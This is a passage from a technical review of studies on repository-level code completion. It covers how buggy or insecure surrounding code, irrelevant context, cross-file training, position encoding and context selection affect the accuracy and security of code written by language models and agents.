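| Reversed operators | InCoder-6B | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Contest mistakes | CodeGen-2B | 37.8% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Contest mistakes | InCoder-6B | 32.3% | 1.8% | 6.4% |

Both models did better with no beginning than with a slightly wrong one. The size of the drop owes much to how Dinh and colleagues chose their cases. They kept a bug only if the original ending no longer worked with it, and the models could not correct the beginning, so a model that wrote the original ending was bound to fail.

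It was often still possible to complete the program correctly. In one exercise, the program must check whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, but the altered beginning subtracts each transaction from the running total instead of adding it. The program would work if the ending checked whether the total ever rises above zero. But in 90% of the cases, CodeGen-2B's most common completions were the same as for the correct beginning. CodeGen mostly continued as if the bug were not there, so its failures have a different cause from those of Codex, which did worse because it followed its buggy examples.

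Having another model rewrite suspicious lines before completion raised CodeGen-2B's score on code with reversed operators from 3.1% to 24.9%. It also lowered the score on correct beginnings from 54.9% to 49.6%, because the method sometimes rewrote code that was already correct.

Models can reproduce a bug even if nobody puts one in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 bugs that developers had fixed in Java projects and gave seven models each file up to the faulty line. The models' next line resembled the buggy version about as often as the fixed one. Of the buggy completions, 44.44% were identical to the historical bug, as were 82.61% of GPT-4o's.

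Since the bug itself was not in the prompt, memorized training data is a likely source, but it may not be the only one. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the variable `iterator2` should come from the object `p2`, but GPT-3.5 took it from `p1`, as the original programmer had. A model could make the same mistake by repeating the pattern for the first iterator, without any memory of the file. Either way, an experiment on misleading context needs a comparison with clean context, because otherwise such errors will be wrongly attributed to the prompt.

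### Insecure code elsewhere in the repository

Two studies from November 2026 make that comparison with current models. Both use security flaws because an attack program can check whether the new code has the same flaw as the old code.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects at 20 places that had once contained a memory-safety flaw. A coding agent, which can open files and run commands in the repository, had to write the missing code from a short description. The description stayed the same, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the repository and insecure in the other. In one pair, the versions differed only by a bounds check (a test that data fits into the memory set aside for it) in a neighbouring file. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read that file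 and included the check in its own code only when the file had one.

When the nearby code was secure, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions compiled and withstood the attack, compared with 42% when it was insecure. All five agents did worse with insecure code nearby, by 25 to 49 percentage points (35.4 on average). They included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models at the time. The problem has therefore persisted, as the Codex team predicted, though the experiments are too different to show whether it has grown. An attacker who can plant text in a repository could exploit the same tendency.

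These 20 cases are not typical of programming, because Sun and colleagues chose places where the project had closely similar code and the agents had to consult the surrounding code to do the task. In a second experiment, three agents wrote 96 complete web applications in a folder that already held unrelated applications. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure new applications by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. So existing code influenced the agents even when they did not need it, but far less than in the 20 cases.

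*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed prompts, which are closer to ordinary completion. Its 145 tasks come from publicly documented vulnerabilities in 51 projects. Each prompt contains a file with a gap in it and some code from the rest of the repository. The model's answer has to pass functional tests and then withstand an attack.

One task comes from the image library libjpeg-turbo, whose GIF reader crashed on images with a width of zero. The library's readers for other formats reject such images. When the prompt included the check from one of these readers, GPT-5.4 copied it and produced secure code in every run. With four other selections of context, none of which included such a check, its code passed the functional tests but failed the security test every time.

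For 74 of the tasks, the repository also contained unfixed code with the same flaw. When Yu and colleagues added this code to a prompt that already contained a correct safeguard, the share of answers that worked but were open to attack rose by 6.3 points. This effect is much smaller than the 35 points in the C and C++ experiment, probably in part because the model still had a good example to follow. The outdated signatures also did much less damage when the prompt included the current one.

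*SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding with its own experiments, reports that models do not carry vulnerabilities over from their context into the code they write. The researchers gave six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, vulnerable or patched versions of 200 functions and had them write code in response. The vulnerable versions led to only 1.0% to 5.5% more vulnerabilities, which was not statistically significant.

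However, the same data contain signs of an effect. About 48 vulnerabilities per model appeared only after the vulnerable version, compared with about 31 that appeared only after the patched one. The researchers call this symmetrical, but the first number is about 50% larger. They used Fisher's exact test, which doesn't account for both groups having seen the same functions, so it can easily miss such a difference. They also seem to have identified vulnerabilities by prompting a model, which is less reliable than testing whether an attack works. The two later studies are better evidence, although the *SoK* result is a reason to expect a small effect when a model sees one short example and doesn't need to follow it.

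### Irrelevant code

To test whether insecure examples do harm merely by taking up space, Yu and colleagues replaced each one with irrelevant code at the same position. The share of working but exploitable answers rose by 0.6 percentage points, a tenth of the increase with the insecure examples. Appending irrelevant code raised the share by at most 0.9 points, even at 32,000 tokens.

They also ran the check in reverse by removing one kind of safeguard from the prompt, which lowered the share of secure answers by 3.9 to 8.1 percentage points. Replacing the safeguard with irrelevant code lowered it by nearly as much, 3.6 to 7.7 points. The drop evidently came from losing the safeguard's content, and the change in prompt length mattered little.

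These results agree with the small average loss when Shrivastava and colleagues gave Codex random code, but they don't prove that irrelevant code is harmless. The figures of 0.6 and 0.9 points cover only answers that pass their functional tests, so they would not reflect any increase in programs that don't work. Irrelevant code can also make a model miss a useful passage. Moving the safeguard to the middle of the context caused a loss of 0.6 points when the context was 4,000 tokens long, but 5.9 points at 64,000 tokens.

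Sun and colleagues also tested irrelevant bad code by placing insecure applications next to the one the agent had to write. The flaws in these applications could not occur in the new program, such as a database flaw when the new program had no database. The security of the new code changed little and in no consistent direction, even when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style. When the researchers gave the neighbouring applications only one type of flaw, the new flaws were mostly of that type. Current agents therefore seem to copy specific patterns rather than infer from sloppy surroundings that they should write sloppy code in general. Otherwise, flaws of other types should have become more common too.

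*A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (2025) reports a case in which irrelevant code did substantial harm. The Eclipse Modeling Framework (EMF) generates Java classes from a formal description of a program's data, and the paper's system uses a language model to fill in the missing methods. The generated classes are full of comments and supporting code that aren't needed for this task, so the system strips them out of the prompt. Without this step, the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved on its first attempt fell from about 75% to 47%. The share that compiled fell by only 7%, so most of the additional failures were programs that compiled but did the wrong thing.

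In the EMF experiment, the superfluous text was mixed in with the code the model had to complete, while Yu and colleagues added theirs to the material from other files. That could explain why the text in the EMF experiment was so much more harmful. The experiment had no control with the same amount of other text, so the longer prompt could also have been the problem.

### Familiar form, wrong content

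The bad context in these experiments looks as ordinary as the good. The two versions of `_nullpager` come from the same project, have the same layout and differ by one parameter. A C function with a bounds check is hardly more like the training data than the same function without it. An unfamiliar arrangement, length or project should have hurt the output with both versions, so the difference in output has to come from what the models copied from the code.

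If so, an instruction that makes a model rely more on existing code should increase the damage, and one that makes it rely less should reduce the damage. Sun and colleagues found this for all five agents. The table shows how much the share of secure solutions fell in the insecure version of the C and C++ projects.

| Instruction to the agent | Loss from insecure code nearby |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
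| Follow the repository's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Beware of bugs in existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

The agents were often capable of avoiding the flaw. When the researchers asked three of them to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they mostly answered that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence by itself, but these explanations match the results of the controlled comparison. The Codex team described the same pattern, in which a model writes worse code than it could because the prompt contains poor code.

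This account doesn't explain the results with Dinh and colleagues' reversed operators as well. Those prompts were also ordinary in form, but the models failed mostly because they did not adjust to the altered line. Familiarity may still have contributed, since the researchers suspect the models fell back on common patterns from their training data.

In the experiment with web applications, warning agents not to copy bugs from existing code helped security less than one might hope. Compared with the instruction to follow the existing style, the warning reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code. The agents relied less on all existing code and did not become better at recognising which of it was safe to copy.

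## Training models on cross-file prompts

Like Codex, many models in the later experiments had no training on cross-file prompts. If the odd format of these prompts was lowering accuracy unnoticed, training a model on them should raise it. The gain from training is therefore an estimate of how much accuracy the model lost because the format was unfamiliar. For a fair estimate, the comparison model needs similar training on ordinary files, because extra training on code often improves accuracy by itself.

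### RepoFusion: encoding each context separately

Shrivastava, Kocetkov and colleagues (2023), in *RepoFusion*, trained a model on the same 63 kinds of context that the earlier study had tried on Codex. They chose CodeT5-base, an open model with only 220 million parameters. It has two parts: an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the output while consulting those vectors. This allowed them to borrow a technique from question answering:

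1. The software collects up to 32 pieces of context, such as the methods of an imported file or the code above the cursor.
2. It attaches the few lines around the target to every piece.
3. The encoder processes each piece separately.
4. The decoder consults the vectors from all the pieces together and writes the rest of the line.

Encoding the pieces separately reduces computation. An encoder compares every token of its input with every other, so 32 pieces of 768 tokens require $32 \cdot 768^2$ comparisons, or about 19 million. A single prompt of the same total length would require $(32 \cdot 768)^2$, or about 604 million.

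Shrivastava and colleagues first trained CodeT5-base on ordinary Java files, then on 435,890 targets with context from 100 Java repositories. The test set has 159,822 targets from 50 other repositories.

| Model | Parameters | Context | Input tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-base, trained on Java files | 0.22 billion | Current file | 2,048 | 48.89% |
| CodeGen-16B | 16 billion | Current file | 2,048 | 54.09% |
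| RepoFusion | 0.22 billion | 4 pieces | 2,048 | 65.96% |
| RepoFusion | 0.22 billion | 8 pieces | 4,096 | 70.38% |
| RepoFusion | 0.22 billion | 32 pieces | 24,576 | 77.32% |

With the same number of input tokens, RepoFusion beat CodeGen, a model 73 times its size, by 12 points. But CodeGen received only the current file, so some of the lead must come from the cross-file code itself. The paper does not isolate the effect of training, because it has no test that gives the same cross-file code to a model not trained on such input.

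On a sample of 12,500 targets, StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model with fill-in-the-middle, scored 79.79% using only the current file, while RepoFusion scored 78.33% with up to 80,000 tokens of context. StarCoderBase may have had an unfair advantage, because it was trained on a later release of the collection that supplied the test repositories.

Training on one format can also make a model depend on it. Shrivastava and colleagues trained a model with the lines around the target attached to every piece of context. When they left those lines out, exact match on validation data fell from 74.82% to 17.18%. Leaving them out also removes information, but probably not much of what lies above the cursor, since the last few pieces in this setup come from there. The team expects a model trained without the attached lines to lose far less.

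### Separating cross-file training from other training

In *CoCoMIC*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared their system with a model trained on ordinary files. Their system follows the current file's import statements and collects up to 128 classes, functions and other items from the project. The code model compresses each item, up to 128 tokens long, into a single vector and uses these vectors as it generates code. They trained several versions of CodeGen-350M and tested them on 6,888 Python statements that call the project's own code.

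| Training of CodeGen-350M | Context in the test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | Current file | 14.56% |
| Current file only | Current file | 15.97% |
| With cross-file code as text | Current file and 128 tokens of other code | 17.00% |
| CoCoMIC | Current file and up to 128 vectors | 21.39% |
| CoCoMIC | Current file and vectors of random items | 15.68% |

The drop to 15.68% with random items means the gain came from the content of the vectors. We can't conclude much from the results about how compression compares with plain text, because 128 vectors can represent up to 16,384 tokens of code, while the text version had room for only 128 tokens. The team also didn't test the original model with cross-file text, so we again don't know how much an unfamiliar prompt lowers the score.

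Even after training, CoCoMIC left much of the context unused. Adding the collected items raised the share of needed names present in the input from 75% to 96%, but the share that the model wrote correctly rose only from 53% to 58%. CoCoMIC also depended on cross-file context, though less than RepoFusion did. Without any, it did 5% to 7% worse, in relative terms, than the version trained only on the current file.

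The cleanest comparison comes from the development of Repoformer, in which Wu and colleagues trained several versions of StarCoderBase-1B on the same targets. They trained one version on fill-in-the-middle with only the current file as context, and another with retrieved code added when it was useful. The table gives edit similarity on short code fragments and on function bodies.

| Training of StarCoderBase-1B | Fragments, current file | Fragments, with retrieved code | Functions, current file | Functions, with retrieved code |
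|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.09 | 63.73 | 47.49 | 50.50 |
| Fill-in-the-middle only | 66.25 | 68.85 | 49.01 | 52.12 |
| Fill-in-the-middle with retrieved code | 66.49 | 70.45 | 49.02 | 53.90 |
| Repoformer, which also learns when to retrieve | 66.22 | 69.95 | 49.77 | 53.56 |

With retrieved code in the prompt, Repoformer scored 1.1 points higher on fragments than the version trained on fill-in-the-middle alone. The versions in the second and third rows differ only in whether their training included retrieved code, and their scores differ by 1.6 points on fragments and 1.8 on functions. Training on single files had already raised the fragment score by 5.1 points, probably in part because the model learned how long such completions usually are. For this model, then, unfamiliarity with cross-file prompts lowered edit similarity by one or two points, less than the retrieved code in those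 prompts raised it.

Wu and colleagues also found a prompt order that worked poorly on functions even after training. They normally put retrieved code before the marker where the model starts writing the missing middle. When they put it after the marker instead, edit similarity on functions fell to about 26, with or without retrieval, while the score on fragments hardly changed, at 69.19. The team suspects that this order broke a pattern StarCoderBase had learned in its original training, where the missing code directly follows the marker. Rearranging ordinary code may therefore be safer than disturbing the markers that structure the prompt.

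### How a model represents positions

The prompts in the Repoformer and CoCoMIC experiments contained at most about 2,000 tokens of text. Longer prompts raise a separate problem, because a model must represent each token's position and may fail at positions that never occurred in training.

Many code models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. A transformer decides how much one token should influence another by taking the dot product of two vectors, one from each token. RoPE divides each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a token at position $m$ and a vector of length $d$, the angle of pair $i$ is

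$$\alpha_i(m) = m \cdot b^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2} - 1.$$

Because both vectors rotate, the tokens' positions affect the dot product only through the difference between the angles, $(m-n)\,b^{-2i/d}$, which depends on how far apart the tokens are. The first pair turns by one radian per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. The constant $b$ is called the *base frequency* and is often 10,000. Despite the name, a larger value makes the later pairs turn more slowly.

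Suppose $d$ is 128, which gives 64 pairs, and the model trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. The slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle, so it never turned by more than 27 degrees in training. Over a distance of 16,384 tokens it turns by 108 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training. Eighteen of the 64 pairs don't complete a circle within 4,096 tokens, so they can reach new angles on longer prompts. These new angles are the usual explanation for why such models break down on prompts longer than their training sequences.

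Raising $b$ to 500,000 slows the rotation, so the slowest pair turns by only about 2 degrees over 16,384 tokens, well within the old range. But a given angle now corresponds to a different distance, so the model needs some further training to relearn what the angles mean.

### Length against arrangement: the OpenCoder experiment

In *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, Sapronov and Glukhov (2025) used this adjustment to separate the effects of length and arrangement. Their model was OpenCoder-1.5B, an open code model with a 4,096-token window and no repository-level training. They collected 1,640 Python repositories and trained copies of the model for 512 steps of 128 sequences each. Most sequences consisted of a file that developers had added in some commit, preceded by up to about 12,000 tokens of context. The context varied between copies and consisted of complete files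 from the project, damaged files, meaningless tokens or nothing.

Every copy was then tested on writing lines from Long Code Arena that use functions or classes from elsewhere in the project. The last two columns of the table show scores for prompts that place Python files from nearby directories before the current file, with the nearest file last. In the rows that name a kind of context, the base frequency is 500,000. All scores are exact match.

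| Training | Current file, 4K tokens | With other files, 4K tokens | With other files, 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| None, but base frequency raised to 500,000 | 13.5% | 16.6% | 9.8% |
| Single files, base frequency still 10,000 | 26.2% | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| Single files, base frequency 500,000 | 25.9% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Project files, nearest last | 26.2% | 37.0% | 48.8% |
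| Least relevant project files | 25.8% | 36.5% | 47.9% |
| Project files with half the lines deleted | 25.7% | 36.0% | 47.4% |
| Comments and documentation only | 26.1% | 36.6% | 47.5% |
| Random tokens | 26.0% | 36.2% | 44.5% |

At 4,096 tokens, adding other files in the repository to the prompt raised the model's score by 10.2 points, even though it had not been trained on such prompts. Training it on a billion tokens of them raised the score by at most another 0.4 points. If the unfamiliar arrangement had been lowering the score much at this length, training should have raised it by more.

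At 16,384 tokens, arranging the same kind of files in the same way reduced exact match to zero. Training on single files did not help while the base frequency stayed at 10,000. Raising the base frequency without training brought the score to only 9.8% and halved the score on short prompts, as one would expect if the model had to relearn what the angles mean. Training on single files with the higher base frequency brought the score to 45.2%.

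This model therefore failed on prompts of unfamiliar length, but not on prompts with an unfamiliar arrangement. The copy trained on single files used just 72 million tokens of training data, an average of about 1,100 per file, with no sequence longer than 4,096. It still made good use of a 16,384-token prompt, which was four times that limit and contained several files. The failure came from the position encoding, and once that was adjusted, the model could handle the extra length and extra files without training on either. Copies trained on 16,384-token sequences also kept working on prompts of up to about 32,000 tokens.

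Training on whole projects raised the score by 3.6 points, from 45.2% to 48.8%. Little of this gain depended on how relevant the training context was, since even the least relevant files gave 47.9%. Random tokens gave 44.5%, slightly less than no context, so the context had to contain real text and not just be long. Smaller differences between the rows are probably meaningless, because scores moved by up to 0.9 points in either direction when Sapronov and Glukhov repeated several runs and let the model also learn from predicting the context.

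The context used in the test affected scores much more than the context used in training. The copy trained on files with half their lines deleted scored 38.6% when the test files were also missing half their lines, but 47.4% when they were intact. The copy trained on the least relevant files scored 26.7% when the test also used the least relevant files and 47.9% when it used relevant ones. Both copies did better with useful context, even though it differed from their latest training.

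Training on contexts filled with copies of the current file, which always contained the answer, seriously harmed Sapronov and Glukhov's model. It completed 96.7% of lines in prompts built this way, but only 34.7% with ordinary project files. Also training it to predict the context raised the latter to 46.4%. A developer who builds training prompts from finished repositories should therefore check that the context doesn't reveal the target too often.

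The conclusions rest on one small model, one programming language and one benchmark, and Sapronov and Glukhov say they may not hold for other models. Their training data also followed Long Code Arena's recipe, though without its repositories. This may have raised the scores of all the copies they trained, but it can't explain the untrained model's 10.2-point gain or its collapse at 16,384 tokens. Training with project files might help more for larger models, or for tasks that require combining several files, since the test covered only next-line completion.

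### Repository-level pretraining

Companies that build code models train on project files at a much larger scale. In *repository-level pretraining*, they join files from the same repository into long sequences and train the model to predict them like any other text. DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder 2 and Qwen2.5-Coder all went through this stage, which used about 300 billion tokens for Qwen2.5-Coder.

DeepSeek-Coder's developers built these sequences by putting files after the files they depend on. For example, the definition of `CaseConverter` would come before the test that calls it, so that predicting the test gives the model practice in looking up a method name. A large project must still be cut into pieces that fit the context window, and a cut can separate a file from one it needs. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) proposes following each path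 through the dependencies separately, so that any two files with a direct dependency appear next to each other in at least one sequence. The method also mixes in general code, because training on a single codebase can weaken a model's other abilities.

Developers often extend a model's context window while training it on cross-file prompts. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that Code Llama's developers raised the base frequency of its rotary position embeddings from 10,000 to 1 million during training on long sequences. Training for StableCode, a model with 3 billion parameters, moved from 4,000-token to 16,000-token sequences and used a repository format. A better score after such training could come from the repository data or the longer window. The OpenCoder results suggest that developers may credit the data with gains that mostly come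 from the window.

The scores of finished models fit this suspicion. On the same Long Code Arena lines, with 16,384 tokens of context, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 48.5% and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B scored 42.3%. OpenCoder scored 48.8% after training on a billion tokens of project files and 45.2% after training on 72 million tokens of single files. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot measure what 300 billion tokens of repository data contributed, but it does show that a model can reach the same level on this task with far less.

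A 2026 successor, *OctoLong* (Paul, Helm and colleagues), starts from a Python file, finds the functions and classes the file uses, and pastes in their definitions, even if they come from libraries outside the repository. It then does the same for the code it has just added, for up to ten rounds or 128,000 tokens. The deepest dependencies come first and the original file last.

To measure how much such sequences depend on distant code, they counted the tokens that become much easier to predict when a model sees the whole sequence instead of only the last 2,000 tokens. These made up about 7% of tokens in the cross-repository sequences but 1.8% in ordinary single-repository code. If so few tokens in a normal repository depend on distant files, training on repositories gives a model few chances to learn to use those files. That may be one reason project files helped OpenCoder so little.

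Paul and colleagues mixed 6.2 billion tokens of this data into a training set of about 50 billion tokens. They used it to extend the context length of Qwen3 models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, raising the base frequency from 1 million to 10 million. The 8-billion-parameter model scored about 3 points higher with this mix than with an older one on each of three tests of understanding long code. None of these tests measures code completion, and the two mixes also differ in their shares of books, academic papers and other material, so the gain is only weak evidence that cross-repository training improves completion.

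### Reinforcement learning for completion

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own completions during training, and a formula scores them. *AlignCoder* (2026) uses this to improve the retriever's search. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, apply it to the model that writes the code. They trained their system, IntentCoder, on 32,000 Python and Java targets from RepoBench.

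For each prompt, the model writes six completions, each after a short piece of reasoning about what the programmer intends. The main part of the reward for a completion is

$$R = (1 + F) \cdot ES,$$

where $ES$ is the edit similarity to the original code. $F$ measures how well the names in the two versions agree, as the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of names in the completion that are correct, and the share of names in the original that the completion includes. Smaller rewards go to completions that have the required format and are exactly one line long. The training then compares each completion's total reward $r_i$ with those of the other five:

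$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_6)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_6)}.$$

It makes completions with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable.

The factor for names widens the gap between a usable call and one that only looks similar. If the original is `camel_to_snake(name)`, the working call `camel_to_snake(text=name)` has an edit similarity of 0.80 and the broken call `convert_camel_to_snake(name)` has 0.71. If parameter names are counted, $F$ is 0.8 for the working call and 0.5 for the broken one. The rewards are then 1.44 and 1.07, so the working call's lead grows from 12% to 34%. If exact match were the only reward, six such completions would all score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

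Dai and colleagues compared IntentCoder with other ways of training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the same data. They also tested the trained models on the Java part of CrossCodeEval, where the prompts contain retrieved chunks that may be irrelevant, unlike the imported code in RepoBench. The scores are exact match.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | RepoBench, Python | RepoBench, Java | CrossCodeEval, Java, BM25 | CrossCodeEval, Java, OpenAI embeddings |
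|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.97% | 26.80% | 10.33% | 15.71% |
| Predicting the original code | 31.53% | 37.43% | 11.87% | 20.35% |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match as reward | 35.13% | 37.50% | 13.18% | 22.02% |
| IntentCoder | 35.93% | 42.47% | 15.33% | 26.79% |

On CrossCodeEval, the untrained model scored 10.33% exact match with BM25, and IntentCoder scored 15.33%. With the better retriever, the untrained model scored 15.71% and IntentCoder 26.79%. Training therefore added 5 points with BM25 and 11 points with the better retriever. Since the gain was larger when the context was better, the model probably learned something about using context.

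Ordinary training on the original code added 10.6 points on RepoBench's Java targets but only 1.5 points on CrossCodeEval with BM25. Much of what the model learned this way was apparently specific to RepoBench's prompts. IntentCoder's gain also shrank, but by a smaller proportion, from 15.7 points to 5.

Part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than from using cross-file code better. The prompt asks for reasoning and an answer between special markers, and some models without this training scored implausibly low. StarCoder2-7B scored 1.80% on the Python targets, whereas the older StarCoder, given a plain prompt, had scored more than 30% on RepoBench's first uses of an import. If Qwen2.5-Coder also often failed to follow the format, any training that taught it the format could raise its score substantially. IntentCoder's lead over reinforcement learning with exact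 match, 2.2 points with BM25 and 4.8 with the better retriever, is less open to this objection because both models were trained on the format.

Dai and colleagues also counted how often cross-file context spoils a completion. From the current file alone, the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 631 of RepoBench's 3,000 Java targets right. Adding cross-file code fixed 301 others and broke 128 of the 631. For IntentCoder, the paper reports 701 fixed and 58 broken, but these numbers match IntentCoder's overall score only if they are also measured against the untrained model's 631 correct completions. They therefore combine the effects of the context and the training, so the fall from 128 to 58 doesn't establish that IntentCoder is better at ignoring bad context. A direct test would run the trained model with and without the cross-file code.

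## How much of the repository to put in the prompt

Many repositories now fit in a single prompt. Paul and colleagues found that the context windows of open models have doubled about every five months, and that 95% of the repositories in a large public code collection are shorter than 50,000 tokens. Retrievers often leave out the definition that a completion needs, and giving the model the whole repository avoids this problem.

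Larger projects still don't fit in the prompt. The projects in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *Skip the Compressor*). At ten tokens per line, that is more than four million tokens.

Long prompts also cost more and take longer to process. Going from 8,000 to 50,000 tokens gives the model six times as many tokens to process and 39 times as many pairs of tokens to compare. *SpecAgent* (2025) rules out whole-repository prompts for completion in an editor because of the delay. Selecting code for the prompt takes time too. Wang and colleagues consider anything above 2 seconds too slow for live completion, and BM25 exceeded that limit in their larger repositories. SpecAgent avoids some of this delay by doing retrieval in advance, when it indexes the repository.

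A further argument for selecting is that accuracy can fall as prompts grow, even when everything fits.

### From 50,000 tokens to 8,000

*Hierarchical Context Pruning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different team from RepoCoder's) tested how much of a repository a completion model needs. The tests used 2,655 Python completion targets from CrossCodeEval and six open models from families trained on repository-level data. The repositories average about 50,000 tokens, but prompts were limited to 16,352 tokens for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 and 8,160 for CodeGemma. The software cut the beginning off longer prompts. Scores are exact-match percentages.

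| Prompt | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | StarCoder2 3B | StarCoder2 7B | CodeGemma 2B | CodeGemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 16.72 | 28.14 | 21.92 | 22.98 | 20.64 | 30.58 |
| With five BM25 chunks | 17.28 | 32.65 | 24.45 | 26.26 | 22.89 | 32.89 |
| All files, random order | 6.18 | 33.94 | 28.32 | 31.45 | 26.93 | 36.69 |
| All files, dependency order | 5.76 | 35.29 | 30.43 | 33.03 | 29.08 | 39.32 |
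| All files without module-level code | 6.55 | 36.20 | 30.73 | 34.43 | 29.30 | 39.55 |
| All files without module-level code and function bodies | 9.83 | 34.73 | 30.02 | 31.26 | 27.34 | 38.31 |
| Hierarchical pruning, about 8,000 tokens | 12.88 | 38.49 | 32.84 | 35.22 | 30.13 | 41.21 |

For every model except the smallest, filling the context window with files in random order worked better than including five well-matched chunks. Putting the files in dependency order, which keeps the files that the current file imports close to it, added another 1.4 to 2.6 points. Deleting module-level code (code outside functions and classes) from the other files also helped. Deleting the function bodies as well lowered the score by 0.7 to 3.2 points, leaving it about level with the score for unpruned files or slightly above it.

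Hierarchical Context Pruning applies these findings as follows:

1. It keeps the whole current file, in fill-in-the-middle format.
2. It removes module-level code from the files that the current file imports directly.
3. In the remaining files, it ranks every function by its similarity to the lines around the cursor. It keeps the best five in full and only the signatures of a wider group, and drops the rest.
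4. It orders the files by relevance.

In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the method with several more retrievers. The 8,000-token version beat the best earlier result for each of the five larger models by 0.4 to 3.5 points. Keeping the signatures of all functions made the prompts longer and raised exact match by up to 1.3 more points, so these models could still use somewhat more context.

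DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B is an exception. Its accuracy fell from 16.72% with only the current file to 6.18% with files in random order. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it was not trained on multi-file data. But prompt length is a more likely cause than the mixture of files, because BM25 chunks from other files slightly raised its score and accuracy mostly declined as the prompts grew. The way this experiment ran the model may also have contributed, since the same model scored 42.3% on Long Code Arena with 16,384 tokens of context.

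### What a token budget cuts

Going by the average sizes that Zhang and colleagues report, the current file takes up 2,272 of the 16,352 tokens in a DeepSeek-Coder prompt, which leaves 14,080 for the other 47,728 tokens of a 50,000-token repository. If the other code is in random order, each piece has about a 30% chance of being included in the prompt.

| Part of the repository | Size in tokens | Kept in random order | Kept in dependency order |
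|---|---|---|---|
| Current file | 2,272 | 2,272 | 2,272 |
| Files it imports directly | 2,976 | 878 | 2,976 |
| Imports of those files, three more levels | 4,004 | 1,181 | 4,004 |
| All other files | 40,748 | 12,021 | 7,100 |
| Total | 50,000 | 16,352 | 16,352 |

The random-order and dependency-order prompts both leave out two thirds of the repository, but random order cuts about 2,100 tokens of directly imported code, while dependency order keeps all of it. The gain from dependency order may therefore come mostly from keeping that code rather than from the order itself. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

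The same problem affects the results on function bodies. Deleting the bodies removes information but also makes room for signatures from files that would otherwise fall outside the window. If the window could hold the whole repository, that room wouldn't be needed, and deleting the bodies might reduce accuracy more. The "all files" rows are also a poor test of including the whole repository, since most of the code never reached the model.

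### Rebuilding a missing file: ReCUBE

In *RECUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) gave models prompts that did fit. They took 20 popular Python repositories created after January 2025 and divided the larger ones into parts that each had a separate function. In each of 366 target files, they deleted the imports and function bodies but kept the function signatures and any documentation. The model had to rebuild the file from the remaining source files, the project's documentation and descriptions of the libraries it uses. This context averaged 71,000 tokens and never exceeded 111,000.

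Each file has about 29 tests, written by Claude Opus 4.1 and checked against the original code. The table shows how often a rebuilt file passed all of them. Agents had to find the code they needed instead of getting everything in one prompt. In the last column, they also had dependency-graph tools that show which files call or import the missing code.

| Model | Everything in the prompt | Everything, with step-by-step reasoning | Agent | Agent with dependency graph |
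|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.57% | 37.29% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 Mini | 33.43% | 33.98% | 31.22% | 38.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.56% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.69% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25.34% | 24.86% | 25.76% | 28.45% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 25.07% | 26.59% | not tested | not tested |
| Devstral Small | 21.76% | 19.22% | 23.82% | 25.76% |
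| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.66% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The strict score also counts only the files a model got entirely right. GPT-5 scored 37.57% on that measure, but it passed 60.43% of the tests in an average file.

An instruction to reason step by step made little difference, from −2.5 to +1.5 points. Hong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already reasons internally, so the instruction may be redundant for it.

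Comparing full prompts with agents is close to a direct test of whether to include the whole repository or select from it. Without the graph, neither approach had a clear advantage. The agent scored 2 points higher with Devstral and 2 points lower with GPT-5 Mini, a difference of about eight files in each case. The graph added 1.9 to 7.6 points to the agents' scores and barely changed the cost, which was about 12 cents per file for GPT-5 Mini. With the graph, the GPT-5 Mini agent scored slightly higher than GPT-5 did with everything in the prompt. How an agent finds context therefore seems to matter more than whether it selects context at all. ReCUBE has no condition without code from other files, so we can't tell from the scores how much that code helped the models.

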